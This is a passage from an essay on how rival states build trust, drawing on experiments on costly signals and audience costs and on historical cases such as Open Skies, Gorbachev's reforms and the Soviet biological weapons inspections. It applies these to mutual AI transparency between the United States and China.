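Two benign players were therefore most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first round had intermediate stakes. Players often cooperated when the first-round stakes were lowest, but this did not convince the other player. Cooperation at the highest stakes was convincing, but few players chose it.

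In Kydd's model, two benign players with trust at one half or two thirds should cooperate in the second round whatever the first-round stakes. In practice, many needed persuading, and intermediate stakes persuaded them best. Two governments on fairly good terms might therefore gain more from a well-chosen opening move than the model implies.

### Fear among benign players

Cooperation fell far short of the model's predictions. With all levels of trust combined, the share of benign pairs that cooperated in the second round peaked at just over 40%, when α was 0.6. The best single case was 54%, with trust at two thirds and α at 1, where the model predicted 100%.

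With trust at one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1, though the model predicted that they would always succeed at 0.8 and 1. Only about one pair in nine would have had two benign players at that level of trust, so these figures come from fewer games than the others. They still count against Kydd's claim that benign states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are. Yoder and Haynes point out that the model itself implies suitable stakes are harder to find when trust is low, so the result casts more doubt on Kydd's optimism about reassurance than on his reasoning.

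The share of pairs in which both players cooperate understates how willing individual players were to cooperate. If two players choose independently and each cooperates 73% of the time, both will cooperate in only about 53% of games. An exchange between two governments also fails if either one is too frightened to take part.

Much of the caution cost players money. Yoder and Haynes calculated when a benign player should have cooperated in the first round, given how the other participants actually behaved. When cooperation was the better choice, benign players still defected 43.4% of the time. With trust at two thirds and α at 0.6, for instance, cooperating in the first round earned an average of 91 cents, while defecting earned 65.

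Dislike of risk may explain some of these choices, but the players' guesses suggest that many were also too pessimistic about their partners. When a partner cooperated, benign players who had also cooperated raised their trust by about 25 percentage points on average, while those who had defected raised it by only 19. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators.

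Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people think in terms of the worst case, as offensive realists say states must. They regard this as a trait of particular people, because many benign players in the same position took the risk. The worst-case thinking also did not fade with practice. One weakness in the evidence is that players stated their beliefs after making their first move, so some defectors may have thought badly of their partners to justify defecting. However, players won a prize for guessing correctly, which gave them a reason to be accurate.

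A few fearful players can make it sensible for the others to defect too. With these payoffs, a benign player should cooperate in the final round only if the partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If a player thinks the partner is two-thirds likely to be benign, and every benign player cooperates, that chance is 67%. If more than a quarter of benign players defect out of fear, it falls below 50%, and even a player who isn't afraid should defect unless the first round has raised their trust. A government planning to offer AI transparency therefore has to consider both whether its rival is benign and whether a benign rival would be too afraid to respond.

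### Would officials do better than students?

Officials have more experience of rival states than undergraduates do, and they may reason more carefully. If so, Yoder and Haynes argue, officials should follow the model more closely than the students did. The finding that intermediate stakes work best would still hold, but the students' low rates of cooperation might overstate how hard it is to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes add that many of their subjects were studying economics at a highly ranked programme and probably understood the game better than most people.

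Other research gives some reason to think officials would behave similarly. In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that scholars had overstated the differences between the two groups. An earlier study by Alex Mintz and colleagues found that students and military officers made significantly different decisions, but it used realistic policy scenarios, where expertise can matter more than in a game with fixed payoffs.

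Officials also rarely decide alone. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues asked individuals and small groups to judge an adversary's resolve, or willingness to fight. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when new information arrived. If groups judge good intentions in the same way, a committee in Beijing that began by assuming American hostility would revise that assumption less in response to American transparency than its members would have separately.

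Players in the laboratory also avoided some of the hardest parts of the problem, because they knew the exact chance that their partner was benign and saw every move correctly. Two governments would have to estimate that chance from decades of disputed history, and might disagree about whether the testers had seen the right model. On the other hand, governments can explain their actions and have far more than a dollar to gain from getting it right.

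### How prior beliefs affect the reading of a signal

People who already distrust a country may dismiss evidence meant to change their minds. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested this with two survey experiments on Americans' views of Iran. Costly signals raised trust most among the people who needed reassurance least, so they drove opinion further apart.

Suppose two Chinese officials are interpreting an American opening. One thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States is benign, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance. If both believe that 80% of benign states and 10% of hostile ones would open up, their estimates should rise to 92% and 47%, which narrows the gap between them from 50 points to 45.

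Now suppose the sceptic believes that 70% of hostile states would open up too, because they could hide their worst projects. The sceptic's trust rises only to 11%, and the gap widens to 81 points. That belief may come from motivated reasoning, in which people accept evidence that suits them and find fault with the rest, or it may be a fair judgement of how easily a hostile state could fake openness. Kertzer and colleagues found that mistrustful people respond least, but this alone does not show which explanation is right. If the concern is fakery, the sender can address it by making openness harder to fake.

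Americans also seem to judge friendly and unfriendly acts by different standards. *Quick on the Draw* (2022), Kim's survey experiment on a representative sample, found that they took the mobilisation of even a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not take the withdrawal of a large part as a sign of goodwill. If people judged AI programmes the same way, one alarming discovery in a data centre could outweigh several reassuring visits.

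Asking people to imagine the other side's position, a common remedy for mistrust, can backfire. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tried it in 2024 with members of the public in China and the United States. They found that people in both countries, especially China, reasoned much as the security dilemma predicts. Taking the rival's perspective changed which policies people supported, often leading them to favour escalation. Someone who pictures how threatening their own country looks may conclude that the rival is about to act out of fear.

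### Costs that receivers overlook or overvalue

A sender may make a real sacrifice that its rival hardly notices. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, studied how sunk costs affect threats. Senders who were more determined to carry out a threat were more likely to pay the extra cost, so the payment contained information. But receivers did not find the threat more credible when the sender had paid.

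Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found almost the opposite error with promises. People were more willing to trust senders whose promises took more effort to send, although those senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked directly, recipients did not say they expected these senders to be more trustworthy. They may have been rewarding effort out of courtesy or a sense of fairness. A government might similarly get credit for a lavish programme of laboratory visits that a hostile state could have run just as easily.

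Politicians may pay more attention to costs than Quek's receivers did. In a 2018 experiment on members of Israel's parliament, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found that sunk costs and public commitments both affected how determined a foreign leader seemed. The politicians' general outlook on foreign policy affected how credible they found these signals much more than their political or military experience did. Replacing an inexperienced negotiator with a veteran who has the same outlook might therefore have little effect on how credible a signal seems.

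Both Quek's study and the Israeli one concerned threats, and people may read reassurance differently. The players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment did respond to the cost of a cooperative move, perhaps because the payoffs showed what each type of player had to lose. A government judging a rival's AI transparency has no such list of payoffs. An official who hears that inspectors saw a country's computing records may not realise that a secret training project would have shown up in them. The inspected country could make its signal more convincing by explaining which hostile plans the inspection would have exposed and letting the rival's own experts check the explanation.

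### Do voters punish a broken promise of peace?

A public promise can constrain a leader only if someone will punish the leader for breaking it. Political scientists call punishment by voters at home "audience costs". Most experiments on audience costs have involved threats, but a few have involved promises of restraint.

In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) recruited 2,226 Americans online and told them that one foreign country had invaded another. The president promised to stay out in some versions and threatened to send troops in others, then either kept to this position or abandoned it. Some participants also read that the president had changed course because of new information, and that military experts agreed.

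| The president's first statement | What the president then did | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Promised to stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| Threatened to send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |

The president's approval was 12 points lower after sending troops despite a promise to stay out than after sending them following a threat to do so. Failing to carry out a threat lowered approval by 22 points. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the promise to stay out as temporary, or assumed that the president had learned something new.

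New information almost eliminated the penalty for breaking the promise. A president who had promised China access to American AI models could probably cite new information as an excuse, for example by announcing that intelligence agencies had caught Chinese testers stealing trade secrets, a claim few voters could check.

Even the 12-point penalty may not be reliable. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and reported the results in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022). Participants again punished a president who abandoned a threat, but they were no less supportive of one who went to war after promising to stay out. Takei and Paolino suggest that scholars may have exaggerated how much voters care about consistency, or that the penalty depends on the time and circumstances. However, an experiment that Quek published in 2017 found that people did punish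 a leader for breaking a commitment to peace.

These experiments don't directly test a promise to a rival. In Levy and colleagues' scenario, the president was deciding whether to join another country's war, and the promise was aimed at Americans at least as much as at any foreign government. For now, the Chinese government would be unwise to rely on American voters to keep an AI laboratory open to its inspectors.

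### How a broken promise looks from abroad

Foreigners may be less forgiving of broken commitments than voters at home. In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2024), Takei told 1,515 American adults about a large military build-up in the 2030s by either China or Japan. Half also read that the build-up broke the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All then judged whether they would believe the country's future commitments.

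Learning of the broken commitment reduced the share who would believe China by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was only 5 points and could have been due to chance. On a four-point scale of credibility, the drops were 0.40 for China and 0.16 for Japan, and both were statistically significant.

This result is more encouraging for reassurance than the failed replication, but the two don't contradict each other, because Takei and Paolino asked how people judge their own president, while Takei's later experiment asked how they judge another country. If a leader breaks a promise, rivals might stop believing the next one even if the leader faces no penalty at home.

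It is less clear how much that would hurt. The broken commitment did not significantly reduce Americans' willingness to work with either government, and only three of eight further comparisons, covering support, cooperation and trust, showed a significant fall. A state that expected its rival to keep trading and negotiating might accept some loss of credibility. The difference between China and Japan also suggests that a country's friends may overlook a breach that alarms its rivals, in which case only countries that already distrust it would punish it.

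A promise reassures a rival only if the rival also expects that breaking it would hurt the leader who made it. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who threatened a US military base and then did nothing. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 points lower than if there had been no threat. The expected drop was about as large for a dictator as for an elected leader, so Americans might take China's public commitments more seriously than theories about democracy suggest. But the study tested only threats, and people who expect a leader to lose approval for bluffing may not expect the same for breaking an assurance.

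In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes a country's threats more credible but its assurances less so, and that a powerful state therefore needs a reputation for restraint. In their survey experiment on a dispute with China, Americans trusted Chinese assurances less after reading that China had broken its word before. The version with broken promises also described more aggressive behaviour, which may explain some of the effect. Takei avoided this problem by describing the same build-up to everyone and changing only whether it broke a commitment. If Cebul and colleagues are right about power, a country's promises would become less credible as its lead in AI grew and its rivals came to depend on those promises more.

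## What happened when past rivals opened up?

When governments opened up to their rivals, they risked real secrets and feared real wars, which no experiment can reproduce. But their intentions are harder to establish, because an experimenter decides which players are benign, while historians still disagree about what some of these governments wanted. The cases also involved aircraft, missiles, germs and diplomacy, so only part of that experience applies to AI.

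### Eisenhower's Open Skies offer

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments. Each would also let the other's aircraft photograph its territory as often as they liked. *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990) traces the idea to a panel of experts who met at an American marine base that summer. They believed the United States was ahead in most kinds of military power but might lose its lead within five years. They wanted a proposal to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. If it wasn't, the United States could start a large arms programme to stay ahead.

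The United States had little to lose from Eisenhower's Open Skies offer. Americans assumed that their society was already so open that Soviet pilots would learn few new secrets. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was the last of Eisenhower's main advisers to agree, and did so because he thought the plan was dramatic and substantive and carried no risk. The Soviet Union relied much more on secrecy. American pilots would have located its bases and factories, and might have found that it had fewer bombers than Washington feared.

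A hostile American government would gladly have made Eisenhower's offer of mutual aerial inspection, because anyone planning to attack a closed country needs good maps of its airfields. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev saw this at once. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955) records his reaction that evening as "100 percent negative". Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov that during the war he would have given a great many roubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov agreed that this was true in wartime, which tends to support Khrushchev's objection.

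Khrushchev said he was convinced that Eisenhower was sincere. He could believe this and still refuse, because the photographs would remain in American files after Eisenhower left office.

The offer did little to improve either side's opinion of the other. By 1957, Soviet diplomats were saying its real purpose was to prepare an aggressive war. They also objected that it reduced no weapons and left out American bases in other countries. The Americans had meant the offer to test Soviet intentions, but it was a poor test because even a benign Soviet government would probably have refused. If 90% of benign Soviet governments and 98% of hostile ones would have refused, an American who saw a 30% chance that Moscow was benign should have lowered that estimate only to 28% after the refusal.

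McGeorge Bundy, whom Boulden quotes, found no evidence that anyone involved had thought of offering the Soviet Union something in return for inspection. The Americans reasoned that any reliable agreement required inspection, so they saw no need to offer concessions for it.

Eisenhower may have made the offer partly for propaganda. He later said he had known the Soviets would never accept, although in his memoirs he described spending the rest of the summit trying to persuade Khrushchev. If he hoped to embarrass Moscow, the plan did not work well. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, written during the talks, argued that the American commitment to the idea had become a handicap and given the Russians a bargaining asset.

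For three years the two sides looked for a smaller first step. In April 1957 the Soviet Union suggested opening about 7.1 million square kilometres on each side, but equal areas could contain very different numbers of bases. The United States then proposed the Arctic, among other zones. Soviet officials replied that flights over nearly empty land would produce nothing useful. When the United States took an Arctic plan to the UN Security Council in 1958, the other ten members voted for it and the Soviet Union vetoed it.

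Governments negotiating an exchange of AI inspections could easily have the same trouble. Suppose each country agreed to open its five largest data centres. If the first country did its military work in those five and the second did it elsewhere, the second would learn much more from the exchange.

The United States might also lose more by opening its AI laboratories than it would have from the aerial inspection it proposed in 1955. A photograph of a bomber doesn't enable anyone to build one, so it could offer that inspection without endangering its technical lead. But visitors to its AI laboratories could copy their methods. The United States is still the more open country, but it may also have the more valuable AI secrets.

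### Gorbachev's reassurance

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, gave up far more than Eisenhower had offered. Kydd used Gorbachev's record to test the theory of costly signals and argued that Gorbachev won American trust only when he took steps a hostile Soviet leader would have avoided.

| Soviet step | What the Soviet Union gave up | American reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in nuclear tests, August 1985 | Little, since it had just finished a series of tests | Officials dismissed it as propaganda |
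| INF Treaty, December 1987 | 1,846 missiles, against 846 American ones, and secrecy at missile sites | President Reagan became friendlier, but many conservatives remained suspicious |
| Troop cuts, announced December 1988 | 500,000 soldiers and 10,000 tanks | The new Bush administration stayed wary |
| Withdrawal from Afghanistan, completed February 1989 | Its military hold on a neighbour | Officials saw it as a real change in policy |
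| No use of force to save Eastern Europe's communist governments, 1989 | Its allies and its forward positions against NATO | Even wary officials began to conclude that the Cold War was ending |

The INF Treaty did the most to open Soviet military sites. Boulden notes that it was the first agreement between the superpowers to require extensive on-site inspection. The signal was the Soviet decision to sign after decades of resisting such inspections.

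The Soviet Union opened some weapons sites to Americans without a treaty requiring it. History News Network's *Classified Soviet documents published in English at National Security Archive website* describes how the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took American scientists and journalists around top-secret sites. In 1989, visitors to Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan saw lasers that the Pentagon had portrayed as a possible threat to satellites, and found them far too weak to be one. Visits like this corrected American estimates of Soviet strength but were weaker evidence of Soviet intentions.

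A hostile Soviet government might well have signed the INF Treaty. Its long-range missiles could still hit any city in Western Europe, and removing the American missiles might have weakened NATO. It would have found it harder to promise, as Gorbachev did, to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. The Soviet army would have needed those forces to invade West Germany but could have defended itself without them. Letting the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall would have been harder still for a hostile government, because the Soviet army lost the territory from which it would have attacked.

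American opinion changed slowly. In January 1989, six weeks after Gorbachev announced the troop cuts, President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that the Cold War was not over. He thought Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies. That May, Bush revived Open Skies as a way for the Soviet Union to prove its new commitment to openness. The troop cuts were still a promise that Gorbachev could have gone back on. But by the end of the year, the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen and he had not sent in troops to save them.

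Even after giving up its position in Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union was reluctant to let its rivals photograph its territory from the air. In the 1990 Open Skies talks, it wanted a limit of about 30 flights, while NATO suggested about 150 for each alliance. It also wanted foreign inspectors to fly over its territory only in Soviet planes.

### Trust or economic decline?

The Soviet economy was in serious trouble by the 1980s, and the armed forces took a large share of its output. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have written dozens of complex accounts of how ideas ended the Cold War, but only a few bare-bones accounts of the Soviet Union's material incentives. Brooks and Wohlforth emphasise economic decline. On their view, Gorbachev retreated mainly because his country could no longer afford its position.

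The Soviet retreat was weaker evidence of good intentions if economic trouble would have forced a hostile government to retreat too. Suppose 90% of benign Soviet governments would have cut 500,000 troops. If 60% of hostile ones would have done so to save money, an American who thought there was a 30% chance that Moscow was benign should have raised that estimate to 39% after the cut. If only 10% of hostile ones would have, the estimate should have risen to 79%.

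Economic decline explains why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the army, but it explains less well why he didn't use force against the protests in Eastern Europe in 1989. The Soviet army already had hundreds of thousands of soldiers there and could probably have crushed them. But a crackdown would have ended Western cooperation and left Moscow paying to support unpopular governments, so even this choice had an economic motive. In *Power, interests and trust*, Forsberg (1999) describes the end of the Cold War as a growth of trust that he thinks changes in power alone cannot explain.

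Soviet reforms at home offer another explanation for why American leaders came to believe the Cold War was ending. In 1989 the Soviet Union held its first competitive national elections in about seventy years, and early in 1990 the Communist Party gave up its monopoly on power. There is evidence that the American belief followed these reforms more closely than it followed Soviet weakness or foreign policy. This supports McManus and her coauthors' argument that domestic choices can build trust between rivals. However, the elections, the economic crisis and the retreat from Eastern Europe all happened within about two years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

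It is also possible that the two sides never trusted each other very much. *The End of the Cold War*, a book chapter on American and Soviet leaders from 1985 to 1990, examines whether they were confident of each other's good intentions. The United States kept its nuclear forces and its alliance, and insisted that a united Germany belong to NATO. A cautious government might have done all this even if it thought Gorbachev was probably sincere. Officials could also feel safer because the Soviet army was withdrawing, whatever they thought of Gorbachev.

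### Missiles and software

The arms treaties of this period are an encouraging precedent for inspecting AI hardware. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems for American and Soviet missiles. The two countries also started small, inspecting medium-range missiles before the long-range ones that mattered more to their security. Rivals might similarly start by counting the AI chips at a few sites and extend the arrangement later.

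But the comparison works much better for chips than for the models that run on them:

| | Missiles and tanks | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count them? | Yes, at known sites | Yes, at known sites | No, because a copy can be anywhere |
| What does the owner need to make another? | A factory | A very advanced factory | A storage drive and a few minutes |
| Does destroying them show restraint? | Yes, if few others remain hidden | Partly, since better algorithms need fewer chips | No, unless inspectors can rule out copies |
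| Would close inspection help a rival to catch up? | Somewhat | Somewhat | A great deal |

Soviet troops who left East Germany could not have returned overnight unnoticed, but a government that deleted its most dangerous model in front of foreign inspectors could restore it from a copy the same evening. The closest AI equivalent to Gorbachev's troop withdrawals would be dismantling the data centres needed for a surprise attack. This would be less convincing than withdrawing a tank division, because most data centres can also do peaceful work and an outsider might not know which ones mattered for an attack.

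### The Soviet biological weapons visits

While Gorbachev was withdrawing troops, his officials were lying about germ weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. It then built a vast secret programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In *Nuclear Blindness*, Davis (1999) counts 52 Biopreparat sites and estimates that civilian biotechnology never made up much more than 15% of the work.

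In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. The American and British ambassadors protested to Moscow in May 1990. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes Soviet documents showing that senior officials chose to continue the deception. Each earlier denial had made honesty harder. When the Foreign Ministry suggested in January 1990 that Moscow exchange some information with the Americans, the defence minister objected that this would contradict Soviet claims never to have had such weapons.

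When Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief, delivered its written answer to the protest, Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, told him that "none of what is written here is true", according to the University of Maryland's security research centre, CISSM (2013). Alibek soon had to show foreign visitors around.

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites, although no treaty required it. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes how the Soviet side prepared. The Defence Ministry refused to show any of its own laboratories. Alibek left out two Biopreparat plants whose huge tanks for growing microbes would have revealed the biological weapons programme. He offered four other sites, including Pasechnik's old institute, which the visitors were sure to ask for and which staff had already cleared of evidence.

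The Soviet hosts gave up little by letting the visitors in. Before the visitors arrived in January 1991, workers disinfected laboratories and removed equipment. A bus driver was told to drive slowly, and the hosts filled the schedule with speeches, long lunches and drink. They warned the visitors that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend two weeks in quarantine, though Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, knew the rooms were safe. A state with a secret weapons programme was willing to allow these visits, so they were poor evidence that it had nothing to hide.

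The visitors noticed a good deal anyway. Davis, a British intelligence officer who took part, recalled in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that he entered a dark steel test chamber at Obolensk, south of Moscow. The hosts said the light did not work. When a colleague handed Davis a torch, one host seized it and would not let go. Once Davis could see, he found dents in the heavy steel door. His guide blamed workmen who had hammered it into place. Alibek thought this was a bad answer because he had prepared a better one, that scientists used explosives there to test defences against germ attack.

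In Frontline's *Frank Malinoski*, an American army researcher on the team described fermenters a storey and a half high and large rooms emptied of equipment. His hosts said that all the work was defensive, but the United States did its own defensive research in just two buildings. At Koltsovo in Siberia, the visitors learned that scientists were working on smallpox, which international rules allowed only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, to keep. According to Davis, when his group asked about it, the hosts kept them waiting for about an hour while making telephone calls.

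The foreign visitors left more suspicious than before. Biopreparat still told its superiors that the visits had gone well, because the visitors could not prove anything. Russia admitted the truth only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Spectator (1993) reported that a decree by President Boris Yeltsin in April 1992 confirmed that the programme was meant for offensive use.

The visitors' suspicions came largely from Pasechnik. Malinoski named Pasechnik's information, along with earlier intelligence, as the main proof that the defensive explanation was false. Without it, the visitors might have accepted an empty room as innocent. The dented door and the struggle over the torch were harder to explain away, but Davis had asked to see that building because he had a map of the site, which Alibek assumed came from satellite photographs.

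### What the Americans showed in return

The Soviet Union's deception did not necessarily mean it planned to attack. The United States had ended its own germ weapons programme in 1969, when its Arkansas plant could make 650 tons of agent a month. According to Davis, Soviet leaders did not believe the Americans would be so foolish. The Americans had made a real sacrifice, but Soviet officials had no inspections to confirm it, and some still assumed the Americans had a secret programme.

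Alibek believed the United States still had a biological weapons programme until he visited American sites in December 1991. The Independent reports that the visit changed his mind, and he moved to the United States the following year. Davis recalled that the hosts described their old programme in detail and showed the visitors rusting machinery. Some members of the Soviet delegation believed them. Davis thinks others later persuaded Yeltsin to keep part of the Russian programme by arguing that the Americans could restart theirs within months.

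A British minister told Parliament in 1999 that American and British officials had visited only four Russian facilities under a later agreement, all between October 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard, 1999). Davis wrote the same year that the West still knew little about what the Russian Defence Ministry's own laboratories could do.

This case resembles AI more closely than the missile treaties do. Fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax, much as a data centre can train a medical model or one that attacks computer networks. In both cases, the host can remove evidence before visitors arrive. Visitors to a germ laboratory may still find physical traces, such as dents in its doors, but deleting a file need not leave any visible mark.

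The tools inspectors may use also matter. Alibek had feared that the visitors would bring equipment that could detect viral DNA, which would have exposed the smallpox work. They brought none, and when they asked to take samples, he put them off. Governments planning AI visits would benefit from agreeing beforehand on which records the testers may copy and which of their own devices they may connect.

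Gorbachev's own role in concealing the Soviet biological weapons programme is uncertain. In May 1990 a senior official sent him a letter about the programme, which Hoffman describes as highly selective. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to their president as well as to foreigners. A leader who invites a rival to inspect the country's AI might similarly be sincere but not know what a military laboratory is hiding. The rival could then judge the leader correctly and still not know whether the country was safe.

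### Germany's quiet July

In July 1914, Germany tried to reassure Britain by acting as if nothing unusual was happening, rather than by opening anything up. Yoder and Spaniel use the episode to illustrate their model of costly concealment.

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A week later, German leaders secretly promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, even at the risk of war with Russia. The Kaiser then left for his usual summer cruise off Norway, and the army's chief of staff and the war minister were also away. On 18 July a Bavarian diplomat in Berlin reported that the government intended to claim that Austria's coming demands on Serbia had surprised it, and to point to these absences as evidence.

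Germany's leaders gave up very little by going on holiday, and a government with no plans would have done the same. Secrecy may have done more harm inside the alliance. When war came, Austria-Hungary sent some troops against Serbia although Germany wanted them used against Russia. The two armies might have coordinated better if more officers had been able to discuss the plan openly, although their general staffs had avoided the question for years.

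Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, had worked with Germany to contain the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. For most of July 1914 he expected Berlin to restrain Austria-Hungary again, and he proposed that the powers mediate. He first clearly warned Germany on 29 July that Britain might fight. Grey learned that Germany was considering war with France when the German chancellor asked Britain that night to stay neutral in such a war. In return, the chancellor promised not to annex French territory in Europe.

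Grey may have waited partly because the British cabinet was divided, and not only because he trusted Germany. He could not easily threaten a war that his colleagues might refuse to fight. Historians disagree about how much Germany was deceiving him. Fritz Fischer argued that its leaders wanted a major war, while Konrad Jarausch described a chancellor who took a calculated risk and hoped to keep the war small. If Jarausch is right, German officials were partly sincere when they said they wanted a local conflict.

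Britain's ambassador in Vienna heard on 16 July 1914 that Austria-Hungary was preparing harsh demands. British officials could see much less of what was happening in Berlin, so Germany's calm should have reassured them less than it did. A government that sees a rival's AI laboratories publishing papers and hiring staff as usual should therefore ask how much of the rival's military work it could see.

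German leaders had to keep their promise of support to Austria-Hungary secret for less than three weeks before the ultimatum to Serbia. A secret project to gain a decisive lead in AI would probably take months or years, and many more people could reveal it. Once the system existed, though, a handful of leaders could decide in similar secrecy to use it, and a cyberattack might begin within hours, whereas Britain had twelve days between the Austrian ultimatum and its own entry into the war.
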